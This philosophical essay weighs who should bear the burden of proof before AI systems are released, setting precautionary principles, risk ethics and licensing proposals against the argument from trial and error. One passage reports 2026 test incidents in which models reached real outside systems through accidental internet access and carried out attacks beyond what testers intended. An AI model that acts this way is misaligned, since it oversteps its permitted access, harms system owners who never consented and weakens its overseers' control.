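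An error may harm people other than those who learn from it. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, note that companies gain from acting early and do not bear the full burden when they contaminate the environment. More's answer is liability, since the common law holds people responsible for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful and victims some compensation. But it works badly if the damage exceeds the company's assets, or if nobody can prove who caused it.

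Wildavsky's argument for trial and error also falls short of establishing a show-harm rule. It defeats a demand for proof of safety before anyone tries anything, but not a rule that allows a small trial and then requires good results before a larger one. Drug companies test new medicines on volunteers, but they must show a regulator the results before they can sell the medicines to the public. A government could similarly limit an AI system to a few hundred users at first and allow more as the evidence comes in. Anyone who wants to go straight to a general release has to explain why the extra knowledge is worth the extra exposure.

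### What three years of AI releases taught

Supporters of rapid AI development think experience since 2023 has confirmed the argument. An open letter that year asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Koopman and Frazier (2026), in *The problem with pausing data centers*, point out that six such periods went by without a pause or a catastrophe. They argue that releasing systems step by step reveals real problems and that deployment has improved safety. For example, they report that GPT-5 makes things up 80 per cent less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3.

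The example fits the mechanism well, because invented facts are common and users can often spot them. But it does not show how much of the improvement came from public use and how much from work inside the company. How much the absence of a catastrophe proves depends on what the critics had predicted. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that carrying on was harmless and a 50 per cent chance that it carried a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe within three years. After three quiet years, that person should lower the probability of the second possibility to about 9 per cent. If the feared risk was only 10 per cent, the probability should fall only to about 47 per cent. Koopman and Frazier therefore have good evidence against confident predictions of early disaster, but very little against a smaller risk, or against a risk from models more powerful than those that companies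 had released.

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause after several AI models got out of control during tests in 2026. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, replies that these incidents are reasons to improve the tests. Testers at Anthropic and Meta had accidentally given models access to the internet, and Anthropic's model reached real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. In an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, an OpenAI model carried out a more complicated attack than its testers intended, using weaknesses they thought it could not exploit. Londoño argues that defenders learned from this and that a pause would let attackers catch up with them.

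He is right that the incidents produced useful knowledge. People noticed the errors, traced them to particular models and could change the tests, so most of the conditions for trial and error held. But these errors happened in testing, before any general release, so they are equally good evidence for requiring more tests first. The owners of the real systems that Anthropic's model reached had not agreed to take part. The OpenAI testers were also wrong about what their own model could do, which is a reason to doubt that developers can always keep their trials small.

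### Whether AI is one more technology

An argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, was about whether these general presumptions apply to AI at all. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an AI pause, published *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* there on 20 September 2023, during the *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. She wanted AI companies to have to prove that their products are safe, instead of everyone else having to prove that advanced AI could be dangerous.

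One commenter asked why the burden belonged there. For most technologies, the commenter argued, society let inventors go ahead and imposed controls only after people had seen the damage, as with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even the US Food and Drug Administration did not require proof of safety until 1938. The commenter still favoured rules aimed at particular foreseeable harms once people knew the technology better.

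Another participant objected that manufacturers must now make sure houses, bridges and toys are safe. The first commenter answered that those rules rest on decades of experience and came after people had been hurt. Even if that is accurate, it does not show that waiting was wise. Trial and error worked badly for asbestos and leaded petrol because they did slow, widespread damage that was hard to trace.

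A third reply divided the burden of proof in two. People worried about AI should first have to show that AI in general could be dangerous. The writer thought they already had, and cited surveys as evidence. Each manufacturer should then have to show that its own system is safe. The writer compared this to nuclear technology. Someone who knows nothing about it may reasonably ask critics to explain what is so frightening about refining ore. Once they have explained it, nobody should have to wait for Hiroshima before asking the makers to show that the risk of an accident is low.

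The first commenter thought this made sense, but saw it as a reason for targeted regulation and against a general pause. To the commenter, a pause seemed to require proof that AI in the abstract can be safe, while a drug regulator evaluates one product at a time. Another participant replied that the difference may be small if a paused developer can go ahead as soon as it proves that its own model is safe.

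The two-part burden is a reasonable reply to both arguments for the show-harm rule. It is consistent with the presumption of liberty, because critics must still produce evidence before any restriction, and it does not require a disaster to have happened. Its weak point is the claim that critics have met their part of the burden for "AI in general". Surveys can show that many experts take a danger seriously, which is probably enough to justify asking questions, but they provide little evidence about which systems are dangerous.

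Elmore (2023), in *The "technology" bucket error*, argues that "technology" is too broad a category to predict anything from, since it includes both hair clips and chemical weapons, so we can infer little about AI from the good record of technology as a whole. But the same reasoning counts against treating AI as one category. AI includes both customer-support chatbots and models that can plan a cyberattack, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

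In the comments on that post, Matthew Barnett defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb that strong evidence can override, much as "lying is bad" is a sound rule with exceptions. Julian Hazell replied that AI could be an exception even if it will probably turn out well. He argued that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be far too high, given the stakes and the difficulty of changing course afterwards. Barnett agreed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI was much too high, and said he supported careful regulation. He objected only to the idea that AI is an exception to the rule that technology is good.

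Barnett's rule of thumb and Hazell's reply can both be right, because the rule is about how likely a technology is to do good and the reply is about how much risk is acceptable. A government that accepted both would let makers sell most AI products without justifying them. It would ask for a justification only when someone produced credible evidence that a particular kind of model could do grave and irreversible damage.

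## Precautionary principles and where each one puts the burden

Precautionary principles differ in where they put the burden of proof. Some require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Others leave the burden where it was and only stop governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Max More wrote his proactionary principle as a reply to precautionary principles, and people on both sides of that argument often talk as if there were only one, usually the kind that requires showing safety.

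The precautionary principle goes back to West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Versions of it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents by the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) attacked it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, recount the philosopher Neil Manson's finding that every version specifies a kind of damage, how much people must know about whether an activity would cause it, and a remedy. Since none of these parts is a burden of proof, a precautionary principle can be complete without assigning one.

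### Rio and Wingspread

Governments agreed on the best-known version in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not put off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment merely because the science is not yet certain.

Under Principle 15, a minister may not refuse to restrict a pesticide merely because scientists still disagree about whether it kills bees. The minister may still refuse because the restriction would cost too much or would not work. The principle does not require the manufacturer to show that the pesticide is safe, so the people who want the restriction still have to argue for it, though they do not need full proof. Turner and Hartzell add that someone could take no precautions and still comply with this wording, as long as they did not give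 scientific uncertainty as their reason.

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein writes that "no reasonable person could object" to versions as weak as this one. But even an obvious rule matters if people keep breaking it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger people disregarded for lack of scientific proof.

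In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger statement. The organisers published it as the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It then reverses the burden by adding that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". People often quote the statement without that addition, and Turner and Hartzell note that what remains does not settle who must take the precautions or pay for them.

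The statement does not set a standard of proof. The Science and Environmental Health Network wrote that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness", which could mean proving that there is no risk at all, a test hardly any technology could pass. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reading a common misconception and interprets the idea as requiring proponents to prove safety up to some threshold. The statement also does not specify which precautions to take. They could include abandoning the activity, making an accident less likely, limiting the damage, or setting up a fund in advance to repair it.

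The Wingspread statement also leaves unclear what counts as a threat. If any conceivable harm is enough, it requires people to show that almost everything they do is safe. If critics must first produce some evidence, it is closer to the two-part burden that a participant in the EA Forum debate proposed for AI. Turner and Hartzell see a dilemma here, because the more evidence critics need before the principle applies, the less useful it is when evidence is poor, which is when people most want it.

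### Rules for the worst outcome

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for precaution before the Rio conference. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he held that when people cannot know the long-term effects of their actions, they should pay more attention to a "prophecy of doom" than to a "prophecy of bliss". Turner and Hartzell complain that he does not say how much more, and the amount makes a large difference. In the earlier example, where a harmful release was nine times as bad as a mistaken restriction, the threshold for release was 0.1. It falls to about 0.05 if the forecast harm counts double, and to about 0.01 if it counts ten times over.

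Jonas's rule could instead be about belief, meaning that people should think a disaster more likely than the evidence suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this would distort scientific knowledge over time. It is safer to give disaster extra weight only when deciding what to do. Either way, Jonas's rule affects how people weigh forecasts and doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone.

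Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, proposed a narrower principle in 2006. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is often too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, because 6 is better than 5. But if the better outcome is 99 per cent likely in each case, the first option yields about 7 on average and the second about 15. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, Gardiner therefore applies maximin only under four conditions:

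- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic, not merely imaginable.

His everyday example is buying home insurance. Most householders would hardly miss the premium, but could not bear to lose the house. Defenders of precaution widely accept the condition about realism. Hopster agrees that nobody should take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe", and notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement".

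The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions pick out only easy cases. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, many other rules recommend it too, so such cases do not show which rule to follow in hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even about the central environmental cases. Gardiner's conditions are still useful for organising an argument about AI. A developer and a critic who applied them would have to discuss whether the danger is realistic and how much the public would lose by waiting, although the conditions do not determine which of them bears the burden of proof.

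The essayist and probability scholar Nassim Taleb and his co-authors propose the strictest of these rules in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). They reserve precaution for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can never be undone, such as human extinction. If an action carries a suspected risk of ruin, its proponents must show with scientific near-certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, Taleb and colleagues recommend weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

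They argue that small risks of ruin add up. If a civilisation takes a risk of one in ten thousand n times, the probability that it destroys itself is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is about 1 per cent after 100 risks, 63 per cent after 10,000 and more than 99 per cent after 50,000. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That follows only if the risks keep coming at a similar level. If each risk were half as large as the one before, the total would never exceed 0.02 per cent. The argument is therefore stronger against a policy of allowing every such release than against a single release.

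Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. The earlier break-even probability, 1/(1 + C), falls to zero as C grows without limit. But holding a technology back may also leave some chance of ruin, for instance from a natural pandemic that the technology could have stopped. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot distinguish a chance of one in ten from one in a billion. Taleb and colleagues think natural risks of ruin are practically zero because life has survived for three billion years. But most species that ever lived have died out, so life's survival is weaker evidence that any one species is safe. It would be better to choose the option with the lower chance of ruin, which requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities.

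They apply their rule to two technologies. Small-scale nuclear power falls outside it, because an accident does local damage and engineers have studied the risks extensively. They argue that genetically modified crops fall within it, because the crops breed with wild plants and nobody can then separate the two. By the same reasoning, a faulty customer-support chatbot would fall outside the rule. A model with published weights that could help people make a contagious virus might fall within it, because the virus and copies of the model could both spread until nobody could contain them.

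### Where the show-harm rule conflicts with them

| Rule | What triggers it | Evidence the trigger needs | What follows | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum | Governments may not cite uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Does not assign the burden |
| Wingspread | Threat of harm to health or the environment | Some sign of a threat, even if cause and effect remain unproved | Precautions of some kind | Proponent must show safety, to no stated standard |
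| Jonas | Uncertain long-term effects | A forecast of disaster | The bad forecast counts for more than the good one | Does not assign the burden |
| Gardiner | Unacceptable worst outcome, with little to gain by risking it | A realistic possibility, without reliable probabilities | Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome | Does not assign the burden |
| Taleb and colleagues | Harm that could spread and cause irreversible ruin | Suspicion, based on how the harm could spread | Do not go ahead | Proponent must show safety to near-certainty |
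| Show-harm rule | Sufficient harm or risk | Whatever standard the rule sets | Stop or restrict; otherwise release | Opponent must show the harm or risk |

A show-harm rule that waits for actual injuries conflicts with the other five. One that accepts evidence of risk can be consistent with the Rio Declaration if it doesn't require full certainty. A government could follow both rules by requiring AI critics to show a credible risk of serious damage, then imposing cost-effective measures as soon as they had done so.

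The same government would still contradict the Wingspread statement. Suppose critics produce one alarming experiment, the developer produces one reassuring experiment, and nobody can tell which is right. Under the show-harm rule, the release goes ahead because the critics have not met their burden. Under Wingspread, the alarming experiment is enough to raise a threat, so the release is blocked unless the developer can show that the model is safe, which it has not done.

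Jonas's rule is compatible with a show-harm rule that, like Feinberg's, requires less evidence when the possible harm is worse. It conflicts with one that always requires critics to show that harm is more likely than not. Gardiner's principle applies when nobody knows the probabilities, so it conflicts with any show-harm rule that requires critics to supply them. The two could agree if the show-harm rule counted a realistic possibility of catastrophe as sufficient risk. Taleb and colleagues allow no such compromise over ruin. Under their rule, critics have to explain how the harm could spread and why nobody could reverse it, and the developer carries the whole remaining burden.

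### The charge of incoherence

Sunstein's main objection is to strong principles, such as the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), under which activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their possible bad effects. He doesn't argue that such principles are too cautious. He argues that they give no advice at all. In the case of a new genetically modified crop, the argument runs as follows:

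1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, unless someone has shown that the step is safe.
2. Planting the crop might harm wild plants. Nobody has shown otherwise, so the principle forbids planting it.
3. Banning the crop might leave people hungry who could have eaten it. Nobody has shown otherwise, so the principle forbids the ban as well.
4. Planting the crop on only a few farms carries some of both risks, so the principle forbids that too.

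The government has to do one of these things, and the principle forbids all of them, so Sunstein calls it "literally paralyzing". He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they trust nature too much. They also worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about ones that don't, such as heat waves. These habits don't always favour restriction, because a kind of AI disaster that has never happened doesn't come easily to mind.

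A rule that assigns a burden of proof can avoid the paralysis, because the default stands when nobody meets the burden, and nobody has to prove that the default is safe. But Sunstein could fairly ask why the default should be exempt from that proof. The Wingspread statement calls for examining all the alternatives, "including no action", so its supporters cannot assume that doing nothing is harmless.

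According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another reply to Sunstein is that he criticizes an unusual version of the precautionary principle. His argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are usually about equally risky. Most versions require a serious threat, and one side's risk is often much greater. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes.

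Manson used an analogy to Pascal's wager to show that limiting the precautionary principle to catastrophes is not enough if a mere possibility still triggers it. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics reply that God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, banning a technology might itself lead to a catastrophe. Manson's objection defeats any principle that treats every imaginable catastrophe alike, but not one that requires evidence.

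*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) offers a formal proof that no version of the precautionary principle can serve as a reasonable rule for decisions with possibly fatal outcomes. In the form that *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) examines, the proof starts from the minimal principle that if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, people should prefer the safer act. Peterson combines this with ordinary conditions on rational choice and a new condition that if an act's ordinary benefits get worse, some decrease in its chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the loss.

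Peterson's new condition conflicts with the precautionary principle. Suppose a drug is changed so that it is less effective but also less likely to kill. Under the new condition, some reduction in the risk of death would make the changed drug exactly as good as the original. Under the precautionary principle, the changed drug must be better if the reduction is large enough, however much less it helps patients. Boyer-Kassem replies that anyone who accepts the principle already rejects the new condition, because the point of the principle is that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a fatal risk.

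Boyer-Kassem also thinks Peterson has misdescribed the principle, because Peterson's version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose a team must repair a leaking nuclear plant. One method has a 20 per cent chance of killing the team through a single fault. Another could kill them through any of three separate faults, each with a chance of about 10 per cent, or 30 per cent in all. Peterson's version favours the second method because 10 is less than 20, but any sensible precautionary principle favours the first. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) stood by his conclusion and pointed out that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the logic of the proof.

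Boyer-Kassem's first reply is sound, but it works only for people who would never accept a non-negligible fatal risk in exchange for ordinary benefits. Few people are like this, since they drive to work and take medicines with dangerous side effects. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, most defenders of the principle as a decision rule accept some trades even with catastrophic risks, to avoid the charge of absolutism. Those defenders need another answer to Peterson.

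### Consistency and proportionality

Steel agrees with Sunstein that risks on both sides are a difficulty, and he rejects several easier solutions. One is to require a fixed minimum of evidence before the principle applies, which fails whenever the evidence against the precaution also meets that minimum. Another is to treat doing harm as worse than failing to prevent it, but a government that bans a chemical is also acting and may itself do harm.

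His own answer starts by treating the precautionary principle as a template with blanks for the harm, the knowledge and the precaution. Two requirements limit how people may fill in the blanks. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not also recommend against the precaution it supports. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. Together, these requirements are his account of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. He also keeps the lesson of Rio, that uncertainty must not become a reason for endless delay.

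One version of the precautionary principle bans any activity that might cause a catastrophe. A new AI model might help someone start an epidemic, so this version supports banning it. But the ban might also cause a catastrophe, because the model might otherwise have found a vaccine for some future disease. This version therefore also forbids the ban it supports, and Steel would discard it. Another version requires scientific evidence of catastrophe, not just the possibility. If experiments show that the model helps novices grow viruses, and nobody has comparable evidence that a ban would be catastrophic, this version supports the ban without also opposing it. If checking customers' identities would protect the public equally well at lower cost, Steel would choose the checks.

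In Steel's approach, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, decision-makers choose among versions of the precautionary principle by setting a safety target, then using the weakest requirement for evidence that still gives consistent advice. The burden of proof on a technology's critics therefore depends on the case against restricting it. If that case is pure speculation, critics need only modest evidence to justify a restriction. They need better evidence as the evidence that the restriction would itself be disastrous improves.

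Steel's reply refutes the claim that precaution can never guide a decision, since some versions of the principle clearly can. It does not save the strong principle that Sunstein attacked, which would also fail Steel's consistency test, and it leaves some hard decisions unresolved. If there is equally good evidence that releasing a model and withholding it could each be catastrophic, raising the standard of evidence disqualifies both threats at once, and no version favours either choice. A precaution can also pass the consistency test while doing great harm. If the harm to avoid is a million deaths, a precaution that would kill 900,000 people doesn't count as a threat under the same version. Efficiency would favour a less harmful precaution if one existed, but if none did, someone would still have to ask whether preventing the million deaths justified causing the 900,000.

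### One model, three verdicts

The model from the beginning, whose biology tests gave mixed results, shows how much these principles can differ in practice. Suppose the company wants to sell access to it online, nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, and scientists expect the model to speed up the search for new antibiotics. Checking customers' identities and recording what they ask would cost the company little. Rio and Wingspread are about health and the environment, but their wording extends easily to this case.

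Under Rio, the company may sell access, but the government cannot use the mixed results as a reason to put off the identity checks. The company could still object that the checks would not work or would cost more than they are worth.

Under Wingspread, the company has to wait. The tests in which the model gave real help are enough to establish a threat of harm, and the company then has to show that the model is safe. Mixed results do not meet any demanding standard of proof. The company could run better tests, or remove the dangerous abilities and test again.

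Gardiner's principle doesn't settle whether the company should release the model, so the decision has to rest on another rule. The danger is realistic and the worst outcome is unacceptable, but the public cares a great deal about the potential gains because the antibiotics might save many lives. If an older, safer model were just as good at finding antibiotics, the public would lose little by waiting, and under Gardiner's principle the company should hold the new model back.

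## The case that developers must justify deployment first

The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a dangerous activity. People who want the same rule for AI give four main reasons: developers expose others to danger, they hold most of the evidence about that danger, they are changing ways of life that already work tolerably well, and the public has not agreed to the change.

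### Exposing other people to risk

Risk analysts often accept a technology if its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this ignores who bears the risk. A polluting factory may bring a country more economic benefit than damage to health, but the people next door carry the whole health risk and receive only a small share of the benefit.

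Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts instead from a prima facie right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others. A company that creates a risk therefore has to justify it to each person who bears it, even if the risk is worth taking overall. The company needs sufficient reasons for exposing Ms Smith, Hansson's example of an ordinary person.

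The obvious objection is that such a right would forbid driving, since every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick identified a difficulty with making an exception for low probabilities of harm. Traditional theories of rights recognise no minimum harm, so stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, and these theories have no obvious way to set a minimum probability. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't work either, because each person in town could veto everyone else's driving and coal fires.

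Hansson accepts that the right must sometimes give way, and looks for the conditions by improving a rule step by step:

1. People may impose a risk if a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it. This lets the factory sacrifice its neighbours.
2. The benefit must go to the person at risk. This would ban driving, because Ms Smith gains nothing from a stranger's trip.
3. People may also share the same risk if each gains from the arrangement. Everyone may now drive, but nobody may trade one kind of risk for another. Ms Smith might live near a factory whose product she never buys, and buy something made in a factory near someone else.
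4. People may trade different risks within a social system that works to each person's advantage. But this would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that everyone at risk gets a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson proposes the fifth rule, which permits driving. But the comparison with driving gives AI developers only limited support, since driving is acceptable partly because drivers have already had to show that they can drive. Most countries require people to pass a test before they may drive, and to carry insurance.

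A customer-support chatbot would probably pass Hansson's test with little argument. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon is harder to justify, because it endangers people who never use it. Its developer could reply that these people still gain better medicines and cheaper goods from a society where companies are free to innovate. This is a serious reply, and Hansson's rule allows it. But the developer would already bear a burden of proof, because it would have to show that the arrangement is fair to these people and that its advantages are worth the new danger to them.

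The right also protects people from governments. Suppose a regulator holds back a model that would have helped find a new antibiotic, and a patient dies of an infection. Although the regulator didn't cause the infection, it blocked a possible cure, so it owes the patient a justification too. Hansson's argument therefore shows that nobody may impose a risk without giving reasons, but it doesn't settle whether to deploy the model when neither the developer nor the regulator has convincing ones.

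Respecting individual rights can also lead to more deaths. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak, but would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. The alternative is to let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, or ten deaths on average. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair to one individual. But refusing leads to about nine more deaths on average, and the neighbours have rights as well. The appeal to fairness is strongest when a few people bear most of the risk, such as those whom a facial-recognition system is likely to misidentify, and weaker when everyone faces much the same danger, as they might with an engineered epidemic.

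In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel compares the release of a new technology to a medical experiment. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and dangers. Even a careful developer will miss some effects that appear only after release, so the release is an experiment on society. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with waiting to see what happens. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows its effects, and by the time people know them, society may depend on it too much to change it.

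Medical researchers must justify an experiment before they begin. Van de Poel adapts their ethical codes into sixteen conditions for new technology. Under these conditions, developers should first learn what they can in other reasonable ways, such as laboratory tests, and there should be good reason to expect some benefit to society. They should then expand gradually, watch for harm and be able to stop. Vulnerable people should get extra protection or a particular benefit, and those affected should be able to withdraw.

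Van de Poel's framework requires the developer to justify the experiment, but not to prove that the technology is harmless, which he thinks nobody could do. The developer can then learn from the experiment, so the framework avoids Wildavsky's objection to "trial without error". One of its sixteen conditions, that experiments should not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises, comes from Wildavsky.

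The conditions are still demanding. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop the experiment afterwards. Withdrawing from the experiment is difficult even with an online service, because other people can use a voice generator to copy the voice of someone who has stopped using it. Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so a developer could argue for an exception, but it would have to do so before the release.

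### Who holds the evidence

A developer knows how it trained its model and can run tests that outsiders can't. The people the model affects may not even know it was used on them. Bouzoukas, who examines AI tools in child welfare, exam supervision and facial recognition, argues that current practice puts the burden of proof on the wrong party, because people have to show that a tool harmed them, while its vendor rarely has to show that it works fairly and reliably.

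Some harms are almost impossible for victims to prove. Hansson imagines chemicals that each cause cancer in five of every thousand people exposed. If a chemical causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, doctors can identify the five victims. If it causes lung cancer, which a hundred of the thousand would have got anyway, cases rise to about 105, and nobody can distinguish the increase from chance. Hansson estimates that for common fatal diseases, a product could kill one person in a hundred without even the most sensitive population studies detecting it. Proposed limits for a tolerable risk of death are usually between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A rule that requires proof of actual deaths could therefore allow a thousand times more of them than most people would knowingly accept.

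Software that screens job applications could do similar damage. If it rejects slightly too many qualified older applicants, none of them can detect this from a single rejection. But the developer can submit thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the results.

The law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, think regulators are also badly placed to prove harm. Many AI companies have far more money and staff than the authorities that supervise them, and court cases take years. Companies may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. Waiting can also make a later ban painful for people who already use the product. Malgieri and Pasquale report that some users suffered emotional distress after Italy's data protection authority acted in 2023 against ChatGPT and Replika, a chatbot designed as a companion.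 They think Italy was right to act, but that a check before release would have spared it from choosing between the harm of allowing the chatbots and the harm of restricting them.

They therefore propose a licence. Providers would have to show that a high-risk system meets requirements in five areas before they could sell it:

- security
- non-discrimination
- accuracy
- appropriateness for its purpose
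- correctability, so that people can put errors right

Selling or using the system without a licence would be unlawful. Malgieri and Pasquale describe this as a presumption of unlawfulness that the provider must rebut. The authority could require audits and renewals after granting a licence, and licence fees could pay for its work. Providers would also publish their justification, or a summary of it, so that people could use it to challenge the system's decisions.

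The proposal follows the European Union's draft AI Act in defining high risk, which covers AI in products such as cars, toys and medical devices, and in areas such as policing, hiring, education and border control. Malgieri and Pasquale are not entirely consistent, because elsewhere in the article they would extend the requirement to all AI systems. To make the scheme manageable, they would start with the largest companies and their most troubling practices.

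A licence could depend on the use as well as the technology. Researchers have found that tiny tremors in the way people move a computer mouse may be a sign of Parkinson's disease. Under the proposal, a hospital could get permission to use these signals for early diagnosis, but an employer that wanted to avoid hiring sick people could not. Licensing each use is more precise than approving or banning the software as a whole, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which people can use for thousands of things that its developer never considered.

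The scheme is also less strict in its details than the presumption of unlawfulness implies. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that providers might have to demonstrate basic fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. The system would then reach its first million people before its developer had proved anything. That might be sensible for a hiring tool, whose faults regulators could correct before it spread further, but it would be a poor way to introduce a model that could help a single user start an epidemic.

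The argument from knowledge also supports a smaller burden than Malgieri and Pasquale want. If the problem is that the developer has the evidence, the law can make it run the tests and hand over the results, which is a burden of production. If the developer hands over everything and the results are as mixed as those of the biology model in the earlier example, it may no longer know more than anyone else about whether the model is dangerous. Superior knowledge would then no longer be a reason why the developer should lose.

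Developers have a financial interest in whether their systems are judged safe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. People whose careers and shares depend on a product find it hard to believe that the product is dangerous. This is a strong reason not to let developers judge their own case, but a weaker reason to require them to show safety before deployment, because that rule still depends on evidence they produce. An independent judge could apply either that rule or one that requires harm to be shown before deployment is stopped.

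A better argument for placing the burden of persuasion on the developer is that it rewards good testing. If doubt keeps a product off the market, the developer has a reason to resolve the doubt and is usually best able to do so. If others must show harm before a product can be stopped, the developer may do better by not testing for it. The incentive works only if good tests exist. If nobody knows how to test for a danger, the burden may keep a useful system off the market without anyone learning more about the danger.

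### Changing what already exists

Conservatives have a different reason for putting the burden on developers. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the British politician Edmund Burke urged great caution before pulling down institutions that had served society tolerably well for ages, because people can destroy them quickly but may not know how to rebuild them. Richard Whately, an English theologian, turned a similar idea into a rule of debate in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He argued that change is not good in itself, so whoever proposes it has to give a reason. He put the burden of proof on the reformer even though he allowed that most existing institutions might be open to improvement.

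Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, applied Burke's argument to AI in a December 2026 essay for the newsletter *Persona*. He had heard a senior US government adviser defend waiting for problems to appear and then passing laws against them, which the adviser called the conservative approach because it relies on experience. Littlejohn answered that this treats society like software, in which a programmer can fix each fault with an update. Burke's modesty about human knowledge led him instead to conclude that the innovator has to make the case for a great change, because nobody can foresee all its effects and some of the damage may be permanent.

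Littlejohn's argument is a direct answer to Brusseau, who holds that innovation is good in itself and that its opponents have to justify stopping it. Littlejohn's model is the sixteenth-century theologian Richard Hooker, who told the church reformers of his day to take the role of plaintiff. Littlejohn thinks the makers of AI owe an explanation whatever AI turns out to be. If it is a new kind of intelligent being, bringing it into society is an enormous change. If it only imitates one, its makers are asking people to form relationships with a pretence. The second half of this argument fits companion chatbots well, but it hardly applies to a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

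Littlejohn asks for a slower pace of change that would give laws and customs time to adjust. He does not want to stop all change, and he thinks anyone who simply tried to halt the AI race would fail.

Whately's general presumption in favour of what exists would have put the burden of proof on Mill when he argued for women's legal equality, since the inequality he opposed was centuries old. But an institution may have lasted because it works, or because the people it hurts have had no power to change it.

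It can also be hard to say what "existing" means. Littlejohn wants to protect established forms of work, friendship and family life. But American companies have long sold software without first proving it safe, so a licensing law would be a change too. The adviser could quote Whately and ask Littlejohn to justify the law. Littlejohn's best reply is that friendship and family matter more than the habits of the software industry, and are harder to restore. This is a good reply, but it relies on how much is at stake and whether people can repair the damage, rather than on the institution's age.

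In *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about human enhancement, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias, which is attachment to the present state of things for its own sake. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence with a new treatment. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to lower it. If the person thinks that would also be bad, they should explain why the present level is about right. If they can't, they may have status quo bias. The test doesn't prove them wrong, because there can be good reasons to keep things as they are, including the difficulty and risks of the change.

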